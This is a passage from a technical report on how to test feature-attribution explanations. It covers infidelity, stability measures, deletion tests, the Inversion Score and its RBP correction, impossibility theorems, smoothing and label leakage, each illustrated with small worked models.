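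In the earlier example of min(x1, x2) at (1, 3), which explanation has the lower infidelity depends on which features the tester removes. Occlusion gives the scores (1, 1) and the Shapley formula gives (1/2, 1/2). When the tester removes one feature at a time, occlusion has an infidelity of 0 and the Shapley values have an infidelity of 1/4. When the tester removes both features together, occlusion has an infidelity of 1 and the Shapley values have an infidelity of 0. Neither list of scores is wrong in general, because they measure different aspects of the model's behaviour.

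Sarpong and Commey trace differences between additive attributions to five choices: how to define a missing feature, which reference input to use, which path to follow between the reference and the input, which perturbations to sample, and how to pass credit back through a network. Computing infidelity also requires some of these choices, which gives an advantage to explanation methods that use the same ones.

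In a user study, Yeh and colleagues trained two classifiers on pictures that showed a bird or a frog in one half and a caption in the other. One relied on the photograph and the other on the caption. Sixteen people looked at explanations and guessed which half the classifier had used. They were right 47% of the time with plain gradients, which had an infidelity of 0.55, and 53% of the time with Integrated Gradients, at 0.35. With an explanation designed to minimise infidelity, they were right 88% of the time. But the study defined infidelity by removing one whole half of the picture, which closely matched the question participants had to answer. The result is good evidence for matching the perturbation to the question, but weaker evidence that low infidelity helps people in general.

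An explanation can also have low infidelity without being specific to the class. Guided Backpropagation produces nearly the same heatmap whichever class it is explaining, yet its infidelity on ImageNet photographs with random squares removed was 0.15, lower than the plain gradient's 0.25.

### Sensitivity and stability

Yeh and colleagues' second measure, max-sensitivity, is the largest change in the explanation within a distance r of the input:

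SENS = max ‖a(y) − a(x)‖ over all y with ‖y − x‖ ≤ r

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, had earlier proposed dividing the change in the explanation by the change in the input. The largest such ratio near x is a local Lipschitz estimate:

L = max ‖a(y) − a(x)‖ / ‖y − x‖

Neither formula contains the model's output. They can show that an explanation is fragile, but they cannot show whether it is right.

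Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, object that an explanation should change when the model's behaviour does. They replace the absolute change in the explanation with a relative one, dividing each score's change by the original score. Relative input stability compares this with the relative change in the input. Relative output stability compares it with the change in the model's output scores, h:

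ROS = max ‖(a(x) − a(y)) / a(x)‖ / max(‖h(x) − h(y)‖, ε)

The small constant ε prevents division by zero when the output does not change. The numerator has no such constant, so the measure is undefined whenever a score is 0, as the correct score for x3 is. The table omits features with a score of 0. In every row, a lower value means a more stable explanation.

| Measure | Exact attribution | Constant | Output-splitting |
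|---|---|---|---|
| Max-sensitivity within radius r | 0.67r | 0 | 0.43r |
| Local Lipschitz estimate | 0.67 | 0 | 0.43 |
| Relative input stability | 1.00 | 0 | 1.29 |
| Relative output stability | limited only by ε | 0 | 1.73 |

An explainer that returns the same explanation for every input always gets the best possible sensitivity score. Yeh and colleagues call this a "vacuous constant explanation" and recommend lowering sensitivity only as far as is possible without raising infidelity. On handwritten digits, SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of an input, lowered both max-sensitivity (from 0.86 to 0.23) and infidelity (from 4.12 to 1.84). The two measures can also diverge. On ImageNet, the explanation with the lowest infidelity (0.04) had the highest max-sensitivity of all those tested (1.33).

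Relative output stability is the worst test for detecting output-driven explanations. In a small step from (1, 1, 1) to (0.95, 1.1, 1), the output stays at 1, but the exact score for x1 falls by 5% and the score for x2 rises by 10%. This change has size √(0.05² + 0.1²) = 0.112, so with ε = 0.001 the ratio for the exact scores is 112. The output-splitting explainer's scores do not change, so its ratio is 0. It passes because it does not respond to a real change in the features' contributions, which is the failure that the fixed-output test is meant to detect.

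A third measure from Agarwal and colleagues, relative representation stability, avoids this problem by dividing the change in the explanation by the change in the network's internal values. Their example is a small network that predicts the same class for slightly altered inputs, although its internal values for those inputs resemble those of the other class. If a hidden layer in the running example computed 2x1 and x2 separately, the step above would also change those values by 5% and 10%, and the exact attribution's ratio would be 1. But the tester needs access to the model's internal values, and the constant explainer still gets a perfect 0.

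Another way to protect faithful explanations is to vary only features that do not matter, as in one of the definitions that *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) reviews. Changing x3 alone leaves all three lists unchanged. The exact attribution then no longer scores worse than the artificial ones, but the test cannot distinguish it from them.

Instability is still a problem for people who use explanations. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola altered a photograph of a bull mastiff almost imperceptibly. The classifier's probability for the breed went from 0.7308 to 0.7307, but the gradient heatmap looked completely different. They found that methods that perturb the input, especially LIME, were generally less stable than gradient methods.

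They also ask whether an explanation should be stable when the model is not, and answer that it depends on the purpose. Someone debugging a model needs an exact trace from output back to input, including any erratic behaviour. Someone studying the subject the model describes may prefer an explanation that ignores such behaviour. Testing for rationalisation, like debugging, requires an exact trace, so an unstable explanation of an unstable model should not count as a fault.

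### Deletion tests

A deletion test removes the features that an explanation ranks highest and measures the fall in output. In *ERASER*, a benchmark for text classifiers, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) use two versions:

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)
sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

Here m is the model's probability for the predicted class and r is the set of words that the explanation selects. Comprehensiveness should be high, because removing the words the model relied on should lower this probability. Sufficiency should be low, because those words alone should give nearly the same probability as the full text. For explanations that score every word, DeYoung and colleagues average the results over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words.

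In the running example, removing the top feature of the exact attribution, x1, lowers the output by 2/3. The constant and fixed-share explainers also rank x1 first, so they get the same result. A deletion test uses only the order of the scores, so it cannot detect a wrong division of credit unless the order is also wrong. At (0.5, 2, 1), where x2 contributes most, both explainers still rank x1 first, and removing it lowers the output by only 1/3. The output-splitting explainer scores all three features equally, and removing one at random lowers the output by an average of 1/3 at either input.

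DeYoung and colleagues' results show how far a deletion test can disagree with human judgement. On articles about clinical trials, they compared the words ranked highest by attention (weights the network computes internally) and by gradients with the passages that people had marked as evidence. The agreement score was 0.506 for attention and 0.016 for gradients. On comprehensiveness, the deletion test, attention scored −0.002, about the same as random words, and gradients scored 0.046. The classifier was poor, with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.429, so the numbers are small. The gap still shows that highlights people find convincing can have almost no effect on the output.

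Deletion tests can also underrate explainers that report slopes. Iselborn, Dembinsky and colleagues (2025), in *The Directed Prediction Change*, found that a common deletion test rated the gradient about as low as random scores, even for linear models, whose slopes the gradient gives exactly. This happens because removing a feature by setting it to its baseline can raise its value. Suppose f(x) = x1, the input is −1 and the baseline is 0. The gradient is correctly positive, but removing the feature raises the output from −1 to 0. The test counts a positive score as correct only if the output falls, so it marks this one as a mistake.

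Their correction, Directed Prediction Change (DPC), multiplies each change in output by the sign of the feature's score and the sign of the change made to the feature. On images of skin lesions, it needed 40 model runs per explanation, compared with 640 for infidelity, and the median running time fell from 5,714 seconds to 577. It uses no random sampling, so it gives the same result every time. DPC uses the order and signs of the scores but ignores their sizes, so Iselborn and colleagues are only partly right to present it as a measure of the same property as infidelity for small changes. At (1, 1, 1), for example, DPC cannot distinguish the exact attribution from the fixed-share explainer, whereas infidelity can.

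### Does the Inversion Score measure something separate?

In an appendix, Tan and colleagues argue that infidelity, completeness and deletion tests assess the forward effect of features on the output, while stability tests assess only how consistent an explanation is. They say that IS, mainly through R, assesses the reverse effect, which is whether the output dictated the attributions. They present IS as a complement to the older tests and deny that it is a special case of infidelity.

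IS ranks the explainers differently from infidelity. With R as the paper's main text defines it, IS puts the constant explainer first, whereas infidelity ties it with the output-splitting explainer. But a different ranking is useful only if it detects the fault in question, and R cannot distinguish the output-splitting explainer from the exact attribution. Infidelity can, with scores of 0 and 2/27. IS ranks the output-splitting explainer below the exact attribution only because of F, which relies on masking features, as deletion tests do.

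The appendix proof that ties IS to ‖∂a/∂x‖ also undermines the claim that IS is distinct from sensitivity. Yeh and colleagues start from the same quantity when they define the sensitivity of an explanation, so if the proof were correct, IS would be a measure of sensitivity.

Tan and colleagues are right that the older tests do not diagnose the cause of an error. The constant and output-splitting explainers both have an infidelity of 2/27, which shows that they are equally wrong but not that only one of them works backwards from the output. An output-driven explainer can also be correct at a single input by chance. The earlier explainer that always gives two thirds of the output to x1 and one third to x2 has an infidelity of 0 at (1, 1, 1) but 2/27 at (0.5, 2, 1). Infidelity, like the correlation of Bhatt and colleagues, is therefore more informative when the tester measures it at pairs of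 inputs with the same output.

Other researchers have not adopted Tan and colleagues' idea of treating an explanation's direction as a category of its own. DFKI's online catalogue groups infidelity, completeness and the correlation of Bhatt and colleagues together because each compares attributions with the model's response to altered inputs. The review behind the catalogue, by Dembinsky and colleagues, sorts its 41 groups of metrics under seven qualities, which include fidelity to the model and continuity but not direction. This omission doesn't count against the idea, because the review's search dates from January 2025, three months before Tan and colleagues' preprint. Within the review's scheme, dependence on the output alone seems to belong under fidelity, because an explanation with this fault will usually fail there.

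### When people see only the top features

Zero infidelity describes the full list of scores, and people rarely see the full list. Consider a model that refuses a loan if its output is above 0.5:

f(x) = 0.3x1 + 0.1(x2 + x3 + … + x8)

With all eight features equal to 1 and a baseline of 0, the output is 1. The exact attribution is 0.3 for x1 and 0.1 for each of the others, and its infidelity is 0 for any choice of removals. If the lender's notice names only the top feature, the applicant will reasonably conclude that x1 was the reason. But setting x1 to 0 would give an output of 0.7, which is still a refusal, and x1 alone would give 0.3, which is an approval.

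A deletion test on the displayed feature reveals this, since comprehensiveness is only 0.3 and sufficiency is 0.7. Selection can also mislead by showing only the evidence for the predicted class (label leakage) or by conveying the answer through the choice of features (encoding).

Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, test a selection of features by adding more features to it. In one of their examples, the parts of a photograph that LIME selected were enough for a classifier to recognise a loggerhead sea turtle, but adding three more parts changed the prediction to "coral reef". They define the stability rate as the probability that the prediction stays the same when a tester adds up to r randomly chosen features. Because "stability" here refers to the model's prediction, a tester can check a single explanation that a patient or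 applicant has received without running the explainer again.

A tester can estimate the rate by sampling. To be within ε of the true rate with probability 1 − δ, the number of samples N must satisfy

N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Estimating the stability rate to within 0.1 with 95% confidence takes 185 samples, however many features the input has. This guarantee covers the rate, not the explanation's faithfulness. Suppose a model returns 1 only if x1 and x2 are both present, and an explanation selects only x3. The model returns 0 for x3 alone, and still returns 0 when either x1 or x2 is added alone. The selection is therefore perfectly stable for r = 1, even though the model never uses x3 and returns 1 for the full input.

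### Inputs unlike the training data

Infidelity, deletion tests and Jin and colleagues' stability rate all run the model on altered inputs, such as a sentence with missing words or a photograph with grey squares. These inputs may be unlike anything in the training data, so the model's output may change as much because the input is unusual as because the missing part was important.

People can raise comprehensiveness scores without improving the explanation. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) adds a component to a text classifier that detects when words are missing and changes the output only for inputs with missing words. On the clinical-trial articles, this raised comprehensiveness for randomly chosen words from 0.05 to 0.65, while the classifier's F1 score on ordinary inputs stayed at 58.2%. An ordinary LIME explanation scored 0.16.

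Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* that a test should not depend on the model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs. Their alternative, AXE, measures how well an explanation's top-ranked features alone predict the model's output across real data. They used it to expose an attack in which a model discriminates on real cases but not on the artificial inputs that LIME and SHAP create.

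AXE is a poor test for rationalisation, however, because it rewards explanations for naming features that merely correlate with the output. Suppose x3 is always a copy of x1 in the running example's data. The two features then predict the output equally well, so AXE gives the same score to an explanation that names x1 and one that names x3, although the model ignores x3. Tan and colleagues set out to find explanations that name an ignored feature. No test confined to realistic inputs could find the fault here, because x1 and x3 never differ in those inputs. A test has to change one feature without the other to show which one the model uses.

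Another possible remedy is to retrain the model after removing features, as the ROAR benchmark does, so that inputs with missing features are no longer unfamiliar to it. DeYoung and colleagues chose not to retrain. Here too, retraining would not show which features the original model relied on. Without x1, a retrained model would learn to use x3 and keep its accuracy, so x1 would look unimportant even though the original model relied on it.

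A tester who wants to know what a model uses has to accept some unrealistic inputs. It helps to use several kinds of replacement value and report whether the ranking of explainers changes between them. For text and images, replacements that resemble ordinary inputs are better than blanks.

### What attributions cannot show

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on feature attribution that no test can remove. Its main theorem covers complete and linear methods, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function.

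Imagine someone who sees a feature's score and has to decide between two descriptions of the model near x, for example that the output rises with the feature or that it falls. Specificity is the chance of correctly keeping the first description when it is true, and sensitivity (in its statistical sense) is the chance of correctly rejecting it when the second is true. Both are for the worst case among the models that fit. The theorem states that

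specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

No way of reading the score is guaranteed to beat a coin toss, which has a 0.5 chance of being right whichever answer is true. The proof shows that for any behaviour near x and any score, some model has both. This is possible because completeness ties the score to the baseline, so changing the model far from x can produce any desired score without changing its behaviour near x.

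Suppose two models each take a single feature, x. Model A is f(x) = x. Model B rises from 0 at x = 0 to 2 at x = 0.5, then falls in a straight line, passing through 1 at x = 1. At x = 1 with a baseline of 0, every complete method gives the feature a score of 1 in both models. But raising the feature to 1.1 increases model A's output to 1.1 and reduces model B's to 0.8.

Testing infidelity protects the applicant only if the tester chooses the right change to the input. For model B, the score of 1 correctly predicts the effect of removing the feature (infidelity 0) but not of raising it by 0.1 (infidelity 0.09). The gradient, −2, correctly predicts the effect of the small increase (infidelity 0) but not of the removal (infidelity 9).

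The theorem applies only to models flexible enough to combine any local behaviour with different behaviour elsewhere, such as moderately sized neural networks. It does not apply to linear models, for which most methods give the right answer. It also concerns the worst case, so the methods might do better on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each dataset and varied single features by up to 10% of their range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as guessing, both at telling whether to raise or lower a feature and whether the output was sensitive to it. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did better on simple tabular data, but no method did much better than guessing on images.

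*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a separate impossibility result for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and proposes scoring groups of features instead. It contrasts this result with Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem, which it describes as being about highly non-linear models. That contrast is somewhat overstated, since model B has only two straight pieces. Scoring groups is still useful for cases such as min(x1, x2), where separate scores for x1 and x2 can't match the effect of every removal but a score for the pair can.

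Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing the question first, then running the model many times to answer it directly. For the applicant, that means trying the realistic changes and reporting the results. For a question about one or two features, this is more reliable than any attribution, but it does not replace an overview of hundreds of features.

### Which test detects which fault

In the table, "yes" means the test gives the faulty explanation a worse result than it gives the exact attribution. The first four faults are in explanations of the running example. In the "unused copy" fault, x3 always equals x1, and the explainer gives x1's share of the credit to x3. The last column covers the eight-feature loan model, where the full list is right but its top feature is misleading.

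| Test | Constant list | Output split equally | Output split 90–10 | Credit to an unused copy | Top feature misleads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | At some inputs | No | No | No | No |
| Infidelity, one feature at a time | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Max-sensitivity, local Lipschitz | No | No | Barely (0.675 against 0.667) | No | No |
| Relative output stability | No | No | No | No | No |
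| Deletion of the top feature | At some inputs | Yes | At some inputs | Yes | Yes |
| Fixed-output test | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if the tester checks the size of each change | No |
| Inversion Score | Only if R = 1 − A | Yes, through F | No | Yes | No |

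## Correcting attributions with forward perturbation checks

Tan and colleagues also propose a way to reduce explanatory inversion, which they call Reproduce-by-Poking (RBP). It takes the scores from an existing explainer, such as SHAP or LIME, and shrinks those that move when someone nudges the input. The model itself stays as it is. (The calculations on small models in this section, and the limits on the published scores, are this report's own.)

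To correct the score of feature i, the tester adds 5% noise to the feature's value while the prediction stays the same, and runs the explainer again. After three such nudges, the tester averages how far the feature's score has moved:

δᵢ = (1/3) Σ |aᵢ(x) − aᵢ(x̃)|

Here x̃ is a nudged input. The corrected score is

aᵢ′ = aᵢ / (1 + 0.1 · δᵢ)

A score that does not change keeps its full value, and a score that changes by 1 loses about 9%. The idea is that if the prediction has not changed, the reasons for it should not have changed much either.

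### The published results

The correction lowered SHAP's Inversion Score (IS), sometimes by a lot. These are the results in per cent, before anyone injects a spurious feature:

| Model | IS with SHAP | IS with SHAP and RBP | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 24.0 | 14.1 | 9.9 |
| Image network | 46.4 | 14.4 | 32.0 |
| TinyBERT | 60.9 | 59.4 | 1.5 |

The abstract reports a much smaller figure, an average reduction in inversion of 1.8%, which comes from the injection test. In that test, RBP reduced the rise in IS by 0.95 percentage points on tabular data, 2.19 on images and 2.39 on text, an average of 1.84. For comparison, the injection had raised SHAP's IS on the image network by 16.4 points. In 4 of the 15 combinations of model and explainer, IS rose more with the correction than without it.

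The large reduction for the image network is hard to reconcile with the formula. If the network's output is a probability, SHAP scores lie between −1 and 1, so δ cannot exceed 2 and no score can shrink by more than a factor of 1.2. Most of the original IS came from a low F, the faithfulness term. Shrinking some scores by up to a factor of 1.2 can raise the ratio (1 + F)/(1 − F) by at most the same factor, which would take F from 36.8% to 44.4%. Even if R also fell to zero, IS would still be 39.3, well above the reported 14.4. The TinyBERT result is possible, because the same calculation gives a minimum IS of 54.5. The image result would need either an output with a wider range than a probability, such as a logit, or a stronger correction than the one in the formula.

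### Which explainer loses credit

The running example, f(x) = (2x1 + x2)/3, shows the flaw in this reasoning. When the input changes from (1, 1, 1) to (0.5, 2, 1), the output stays the same, but the exact scores for x1 and x2 each change by 1/3. δ is therefore 1/3 for both, and RBP reduces the scores from (2/3, 1/3, 0) to (0.645, 0.323, 0), which no longer add up to the output. The output-splitting explainer's scores do not change between the two inputs, so its δ is zero and RBP leaves all of its scores as they were, including the one for x3, which has no effect on the output.

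This move changes two features at once, whereas RBP nudges one at a time. Single nudges give a similar result if the prediction is a class, such as "yes" for any output above 0.5. Raising x1 by 0.05 keeps the answer at "yes", but it changes the exact score for x1 by 0.033 and the output-splitting score by 0.011. The constant explainer's score does not change. RBP therefore makes the largest correction to the exact score, which is the best explanation, although all the corrections are tiny.

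Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, deal with part of this problem. They argue that a tester should compare explanations only between inputs with similar logits for the predicted class, not just the same predicted class. They trained a generative network to produce such inputs and measured how much the attributions changed. They allowed the logits to differ by up to 5, which is a loose standard because, in a two-class model with a single logit, a fall from 5 to 0 takes the probability from 99% to 50%.

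A stricter limit would not be enough, because their measure, like RBP, penalises any change in attribution between inputs with similar outputs. In the fixed-output move, the exact attribution changes by a distance of 0.47 and the output-splitting one by 0, the best possible result. Their own experiments suggest the same problem: SmoothGrad came second for robustness but had the lowest fidelity, measured with the correlation of Bhatt and colleagues, while Integrated Gradients was less robust but had higher fidelity.

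RBP corrects for erratic scores, such as those LIME can return when it draws different samples. Scores that depend only on the output are a different fault, which RBP does not correct.

### The theorems

Tan and colleagues state in Theorems 5.1 to 5.3 that RBP strictly improves R and F and drives the score of a spurious feature to zero, but none of these results holds in general.

Dividing a feature's score by a fixed number does not change its correlation with the output, so R stays the same. F, once divided by the sum of the absolute scores, does not change if every score shrinks by the same factor. Both conditions hold for a model that averages ten features if the tester adds the same amount of noise to each. Every exact score then moves equally far at every input, so all ten scores shrink by the same factor, and R, F and IS do not change.

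The correction can even lower F. In the running example, the model gives x1 twice the weight of x2, so a nudge of 0.05 moves x1's score twice as far. RBP therefore takes proportionally more from x1, the more important feature, and F falls from 0.5556 to 0.5554.

A spurious feature's score approaches zero only as δ grows without limit. Removing 90% of the score requires a δ of 90. If the model outputs a probability, δ is at most 2, so a spurious feature keeps at least five sixths of its original SHAP score.

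How much RBP shrinks an attribution score also depends on the units of the output. Suppose a lender multiplies the output of the running example by 1,000 to get a credit score. The same nudge of 0.05 now moves the attribution score of x1 by 33 instead of 0.033, and RBP removes 77% of it instead of 0.3%. The corrected attribution scores of x1 and x2 are 154 and 125, although the model still gives x1 twice the weight of x2. Dividing δ by the size of the original attribution score would remove this dependence on units, but RBP would still shrink correct scores that move for good reason.

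### Measuring the effect directly

RBP is supposed to add a forward check, but δ contains only changes in the explanation. It never compares a feature's score with the feature's effect on the output. The simplest way to measure that effect is to run the model without the explainer.

Bilodeau and colleagues used forward perturbation checks to get the right answers for their experiments. They made 20 copies of an input, spread one feature evenly over a range around its original value, and compared the model's average output for the higher values with its average for the lower ones. For a loan model, this shows whether raising the feature would help the applicant. The check takes 20 model runs per feature, so a loan form with ten entries needs 200 runs, and an image of 224 by 224 pixels would need about a million.

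A feature with an attribution score near zero can still affect the output, and direct measurement can also correct the common mistake of assuming otherwise. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which researchers took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the trial's result. For the model f(x) = x(1 − x), with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, any attribution that satisfies completeness gives the feature a score of zero, because the output is 0 at both points. Yet raising the feature from 1 to 1.1 lowers the output by 0.11.

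This also happens with simple models. Bilodeau and colleagues consider functions of the form axⁿ − x at the input x = 1, with a drawn at random from a normal distribution. They prove that, for a range of baselines, the sign of a complete and linear attribution, such as SHAP or Integrated Gradients, differs from the sign of the slope between a quarter and a half of the time. The gradient is the slope by definition, and they prove that it reliably detects whether a small enough change to a feature matters, but this guarantee does not extend to larger changes.

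Larger changes are the subject of *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions* (2022), which recommends replacing derivatives with forward differences:

f(x with feature i raised by h) − f(x)

The result is in the units of the output, and people can use it to answer questions they have, such as what an extra £1,000 of income would do. The paper extends the idea to several features at once, which matters when they interact. If the output is min(x1, x2) and both features equal 1, raising either one alone does nothing, but raising both by 1 raises the output by 1. An applicant who saw only the two separate effects would wrongly conclude that no change could help.

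A forward difference compares only two points, so it can miss how the model's output changes between them. The paper therefore adds a measure of non-linearity. It also warns against averaging the effects over all inputs, and proposes dividing the inputs into regions and reporting an average for each.

### Fitting attributions to the model's responses

Someone who needs a full list of scores can fit one to the model's behaviour. For any chosen set of perturbations, Yeh and colleagues derive the attribution with the lowest possible infidelity. Sarpong and Commey write it as a least-squares solution:

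a* = E[I Iᵀ]⁻¹ · E[I · (f(x) − f(x − I))]

In practice, the tester subtracts many different perturbations I from the input, records how far the output falls each time, and fits a linear regression (without an intercept) that predicts the fall from the perturbation. The coefficients are the new attributions. The regression doesn't use the old scores, so their errors cannot carry over. In the running example it returns (2/3, 1/3, 0) whichever explainer the tester started with, provided the perturbations vary the three features separately.

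For a model that is not a weighted sum, the fit is only approximate. In the earlier example of min(x1, x2) at (1, 3), removing x1, x2 or both lowers the output from 1 to 0. If the tester makes these three removals equally often, the best-fitting contributions are 2/3 for each feature, with an infidelity of 1/9. The infidelity is 1/6 for the Shapley values (1/2, 1/2) and 1/3 for the occlusion scores (1, 1). But the fitted contributions add up to 4/3, more than the whole output, so a reader should not take them as shares of it.

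The choice of perturbations can bring back the original problem. If the tester always removes x1 and x3 together in the running example, the tester cannot tell which of them lowered the output, and the matrix in the formula has no inverse. Yeh and colleagues suggest using a pseudo-inverse instead, which selects the solution with the smallest scores. This gives x1 and x3 equal credit and returns (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), the same scores as the output-splitting explainer. To find out whether the model uses x3, the tester has to vary it separately from x1.

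Yeh and colleagues tested a version for photographs that removes random squares. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures, its infidelity was 2.27, compared with 5.78 for SHAP and about 16 for Integrated Gradients. It was bound to do well, because the test used the same squares as the fit. The weight-randomisation check is more independent. When they randomised the last layer of a large network, the rank correlation between the old and new heatmaps, ignoring signs, was 0.28 for the fitted attributions and 0.57 to 0.62 for the others. With signs kept, all the explainers had low correlations, so the fitted attributions lost their advantage on this check.

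Combining existing attributions takes less computation. *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions* (2024) takes a weighted average of several explainers' scores, with the weights chosen to make the result more robust and more faithful. Averaging the constant list (1, 0, 0) and the output-splitting list (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) equally gives (2/3, 1/6, 1/6). Its infidelity when removing one feature at a time is 1/54, a quarter of that of either list alone. Averaging can cancel errors that differ between explainers, but not errors they share. Both lists give x2 and x3 the same score, so any weighted average of them does too, and x3 still gets a sixth of the credit here.

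### Smoothing

Smoothing averages an explanation over many slightly altered copies of the input. Yeh and colleagues prove that this cannot raise max-sensitivity above its average in the surrounding area. They also give a condition under which it reduces infidelity:

infidelity after smoothing ≤ C₂ / (1 − 2√C₁) × average infidelity near x

C₁ is small when the model's response varies little near x compared with the explanation's errors. C₂ is at most 1, and it is small when the errors at neighbouring inputs cancel out. For example, with C₁ = 0.01 and C₂ = 0.4, smoothing at least halves the average infidelity. The theorem allows C₁ to be as large as 0.71, but the bound is useful only when C₁ is below 0.25, since the denominator is otherwise zero or negative.

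The condition explains why smoothing helps with noise but not with rationalisation. The output-splitting explainer wrongly gives x3 a third of the credit at every nearby input, so averaging over symmetric noise still returns (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), with the same infidelity.

Even for gradients, the benefit of smoothing varies. On ImageNet photographs, SmoothGrad halved the gradient's max-sensitivity, from 1.16 to 0.59, but barely changed its infidelity, from 0.25 to 0.24. In Yeh and colleagues' study of whether people could tell if a classifier relied on a photograph or its caption, smoothing lowered infidelity from 0.55 to 0.38, but participants using the smoothed gradients were right 50% of the time, no better than guessing.

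Too much smoothing does harm, and Chen and colleagues cite evidence that averaging over a region can drastically reduce faithfulness. Sarpong and Commey see a conflict between describing the model at x and describing its average behaviour around x. Suppose the output rises with slope 1 until the feature reaches 1 and is flat after that. At an input of 1.1, the plain gradient is 0, while the smoothed gradient, averaged between 0.6 and 1.6, is 0.4. If the feature falls by 0.05, the output does not change, so the plain gradient is right. If the feature falls by 0.5, the output falls by 0.4. The smoothed gradient is then closer, because it predicts a fall of 0.2 and the plain gradient predicts none.

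Yeh and colleagues found that SmoothGrad improved fidelity, while Kiourti and colleagues ranked it last. The results differ partly because the two studies altered the inputs differently. Kiourti and colleagues also added up slopes as if they were contributions, which puts SmoothGrad at a disadvantage when the test removes pixels completely.

Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, treat smoothing as a filter that removes fine detail from a heatmap. They measure the heatmap's average spatial frequency, which is higher for grainier images, and estimate lost faithfulness by how far this value is from the plain gradient's. On a convolutional network, the plain gradient scored 0.390 and SmoothGrad 0.286, a gap of 0.104, while the gap for Integrated Gradients was only 0.007. This measure assumes that the plain gradient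 is perfectly faithful. It also ignores position, so shifting the plain gradient's heatmap sideways would still give a gap of zero.

Their alternative is to make the network itself smoother. They replaced its activation function, which has a sharp corner, with a rounded version and retrained the network. The plain gradient's frequency fell to 0.202 without any smoothing of the explanation, and applying SmoothGrad then produced a gap of only 0.005. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) combines smoothing inside the network with adversarial training, in which the model is trained on inputs altered to cause errors. Adversarial training made the heatmaps sparser but could make them less stable relative to changes in the output. Adding the smoothing made them more stable when the input changed slightly, and in a pixel-removal test they were about as faithful as with adversarial training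 alone.

A developer can retrain a model before releasing it. However, retraining cannot correct the explanation of a decision that someone has already received, because the retrained network is a different model and may reach its answers differently.

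## Testing whether an explanation overstates the class it explains

Correct scores can still mislead someone who sees only some of them. *Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) illustrates label leakage with a hypothetical model that reads a discharge note and gives the patient a 55% chance of returning to hospital. The note includes the phrase "pt denies chest pain". If an explanation highlights the words that favour readmission and leaves out "denies", the chance may appear to be 80%.

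SHAP, LIME, Integrated Gradients and most other attribution methods are class-dependent, meaning they can return a different list of scores for each class. An explainer needs this property to pass the random-logit test, but the property becomes a problem when people see only the top of one list.

### One input, two convincing explanations

Suppose a model chooses between two equally common classes, A and B, by adding up contributions to the log-odds of A, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of A. Three features contribute +1.0, +0.6 and −1.5. The total is 0.1, so p is 52.5%. If the features are independent within each class, a missing feature contributes nothing, and anyone can work out what a partial list implies. (The calculations on this example, and others not credited to a source, are this reference's own.)

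| Features shown | Probability of A | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 52.5% | 47.5% |
| x1 and x2, which favour A | 83.2% | 16.8% |
| x3, which favours B | 18.2% | 81.8% |
| x1 and x3, the two largest contributions | 37.8% | 62.2% |

Someone who asks why the answer is A sees as strong a case as someone who asks why it is B, even though the model gives the two classes nearly equal probability. Ranking the features by the absolute size of their contributions doesn't solve this, because the two largest contributions together favour the wrong class.

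As with the eight-feature loan model, the full list (1.0, 0.6, −1.5) has zero infidelity, here on the log-odds scale. The problem does show up in sufficiency, the deletion measure from ERASER, which is 0.525 − 0.832 = −0.31 for x1 and x2. A clearly negative value is a sign of leakage, but testers can easily misread it as an excellent result because lower sufficiency is normally better.

### Three lemmas

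Jethani and colleagues grade an explanation by the logarithm of the probability that its features give to the true label, averaged over many cases. Zero is perfect, and a coin toss between two classes scores −0.69. If the model's probabilities are accurate, inputs like the one above belong to A 52.5% of the time, which gives these averages:

| Features shown | Probability of the true label if it is A | Probability of the true label if it is B | Average log |
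|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 52.5% | 47.5% | −0.69 |
| Those favouring the true label | 83.2% | 81.8% | −0.19 |
| Those favouring the predicted label, A | 83.2% | 16.8% | −0.94 |

Lemma 1 states that explanations made with the true label can predict that label better than the full input does. In the proof, x1 lies between 0 and 1, x2 is always 1/2, and the label is 1 with probability (x1 + x2)/2. The explainer shows x1 when x1 favours the true label and the uninformative x2 when it doesn't. Hiding the unfavourable evidence raises the average log probability of the true label from −0.65 with both features to −0.55 with one.

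Lemma 2 rules this out, on average, for any method that chooses features from the input alone, because selecting part of an input cannot add information about the label. This includes class-dependent methods that explain the predicted label, since the prediction is a function of the input. In the table, the confident prediction of 83.2% gains a little when the answer is A but loses much more when it is B.

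Explanations made with the predicted label can still make that label look too likely for particular inputs (Lemma 3). The proof uses two binary features, with x1 equal to 1 in 80% of cases and x2 equal to 1 in half of them. The first of three classes has 100% probability when x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, and 50% otherwise, so the model always predicts it. The explainer shows x1 if x1 is 1, and x2 if x1 is 0. The displayed feature implies a probability of 75% when both features are 1, and 90% when both are 0. The correct probability is 50% in both cases, which the hidden feature alone would have implied.

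Lemma 3 shows only that such an explainer exists, not that other kinds are safe. Any explanation that leaves out evidence can overstate a class for some inputs.

### Drawing an inclusion curve

Jethani and colleagues turn this into a test with a second model, called a surrogate:

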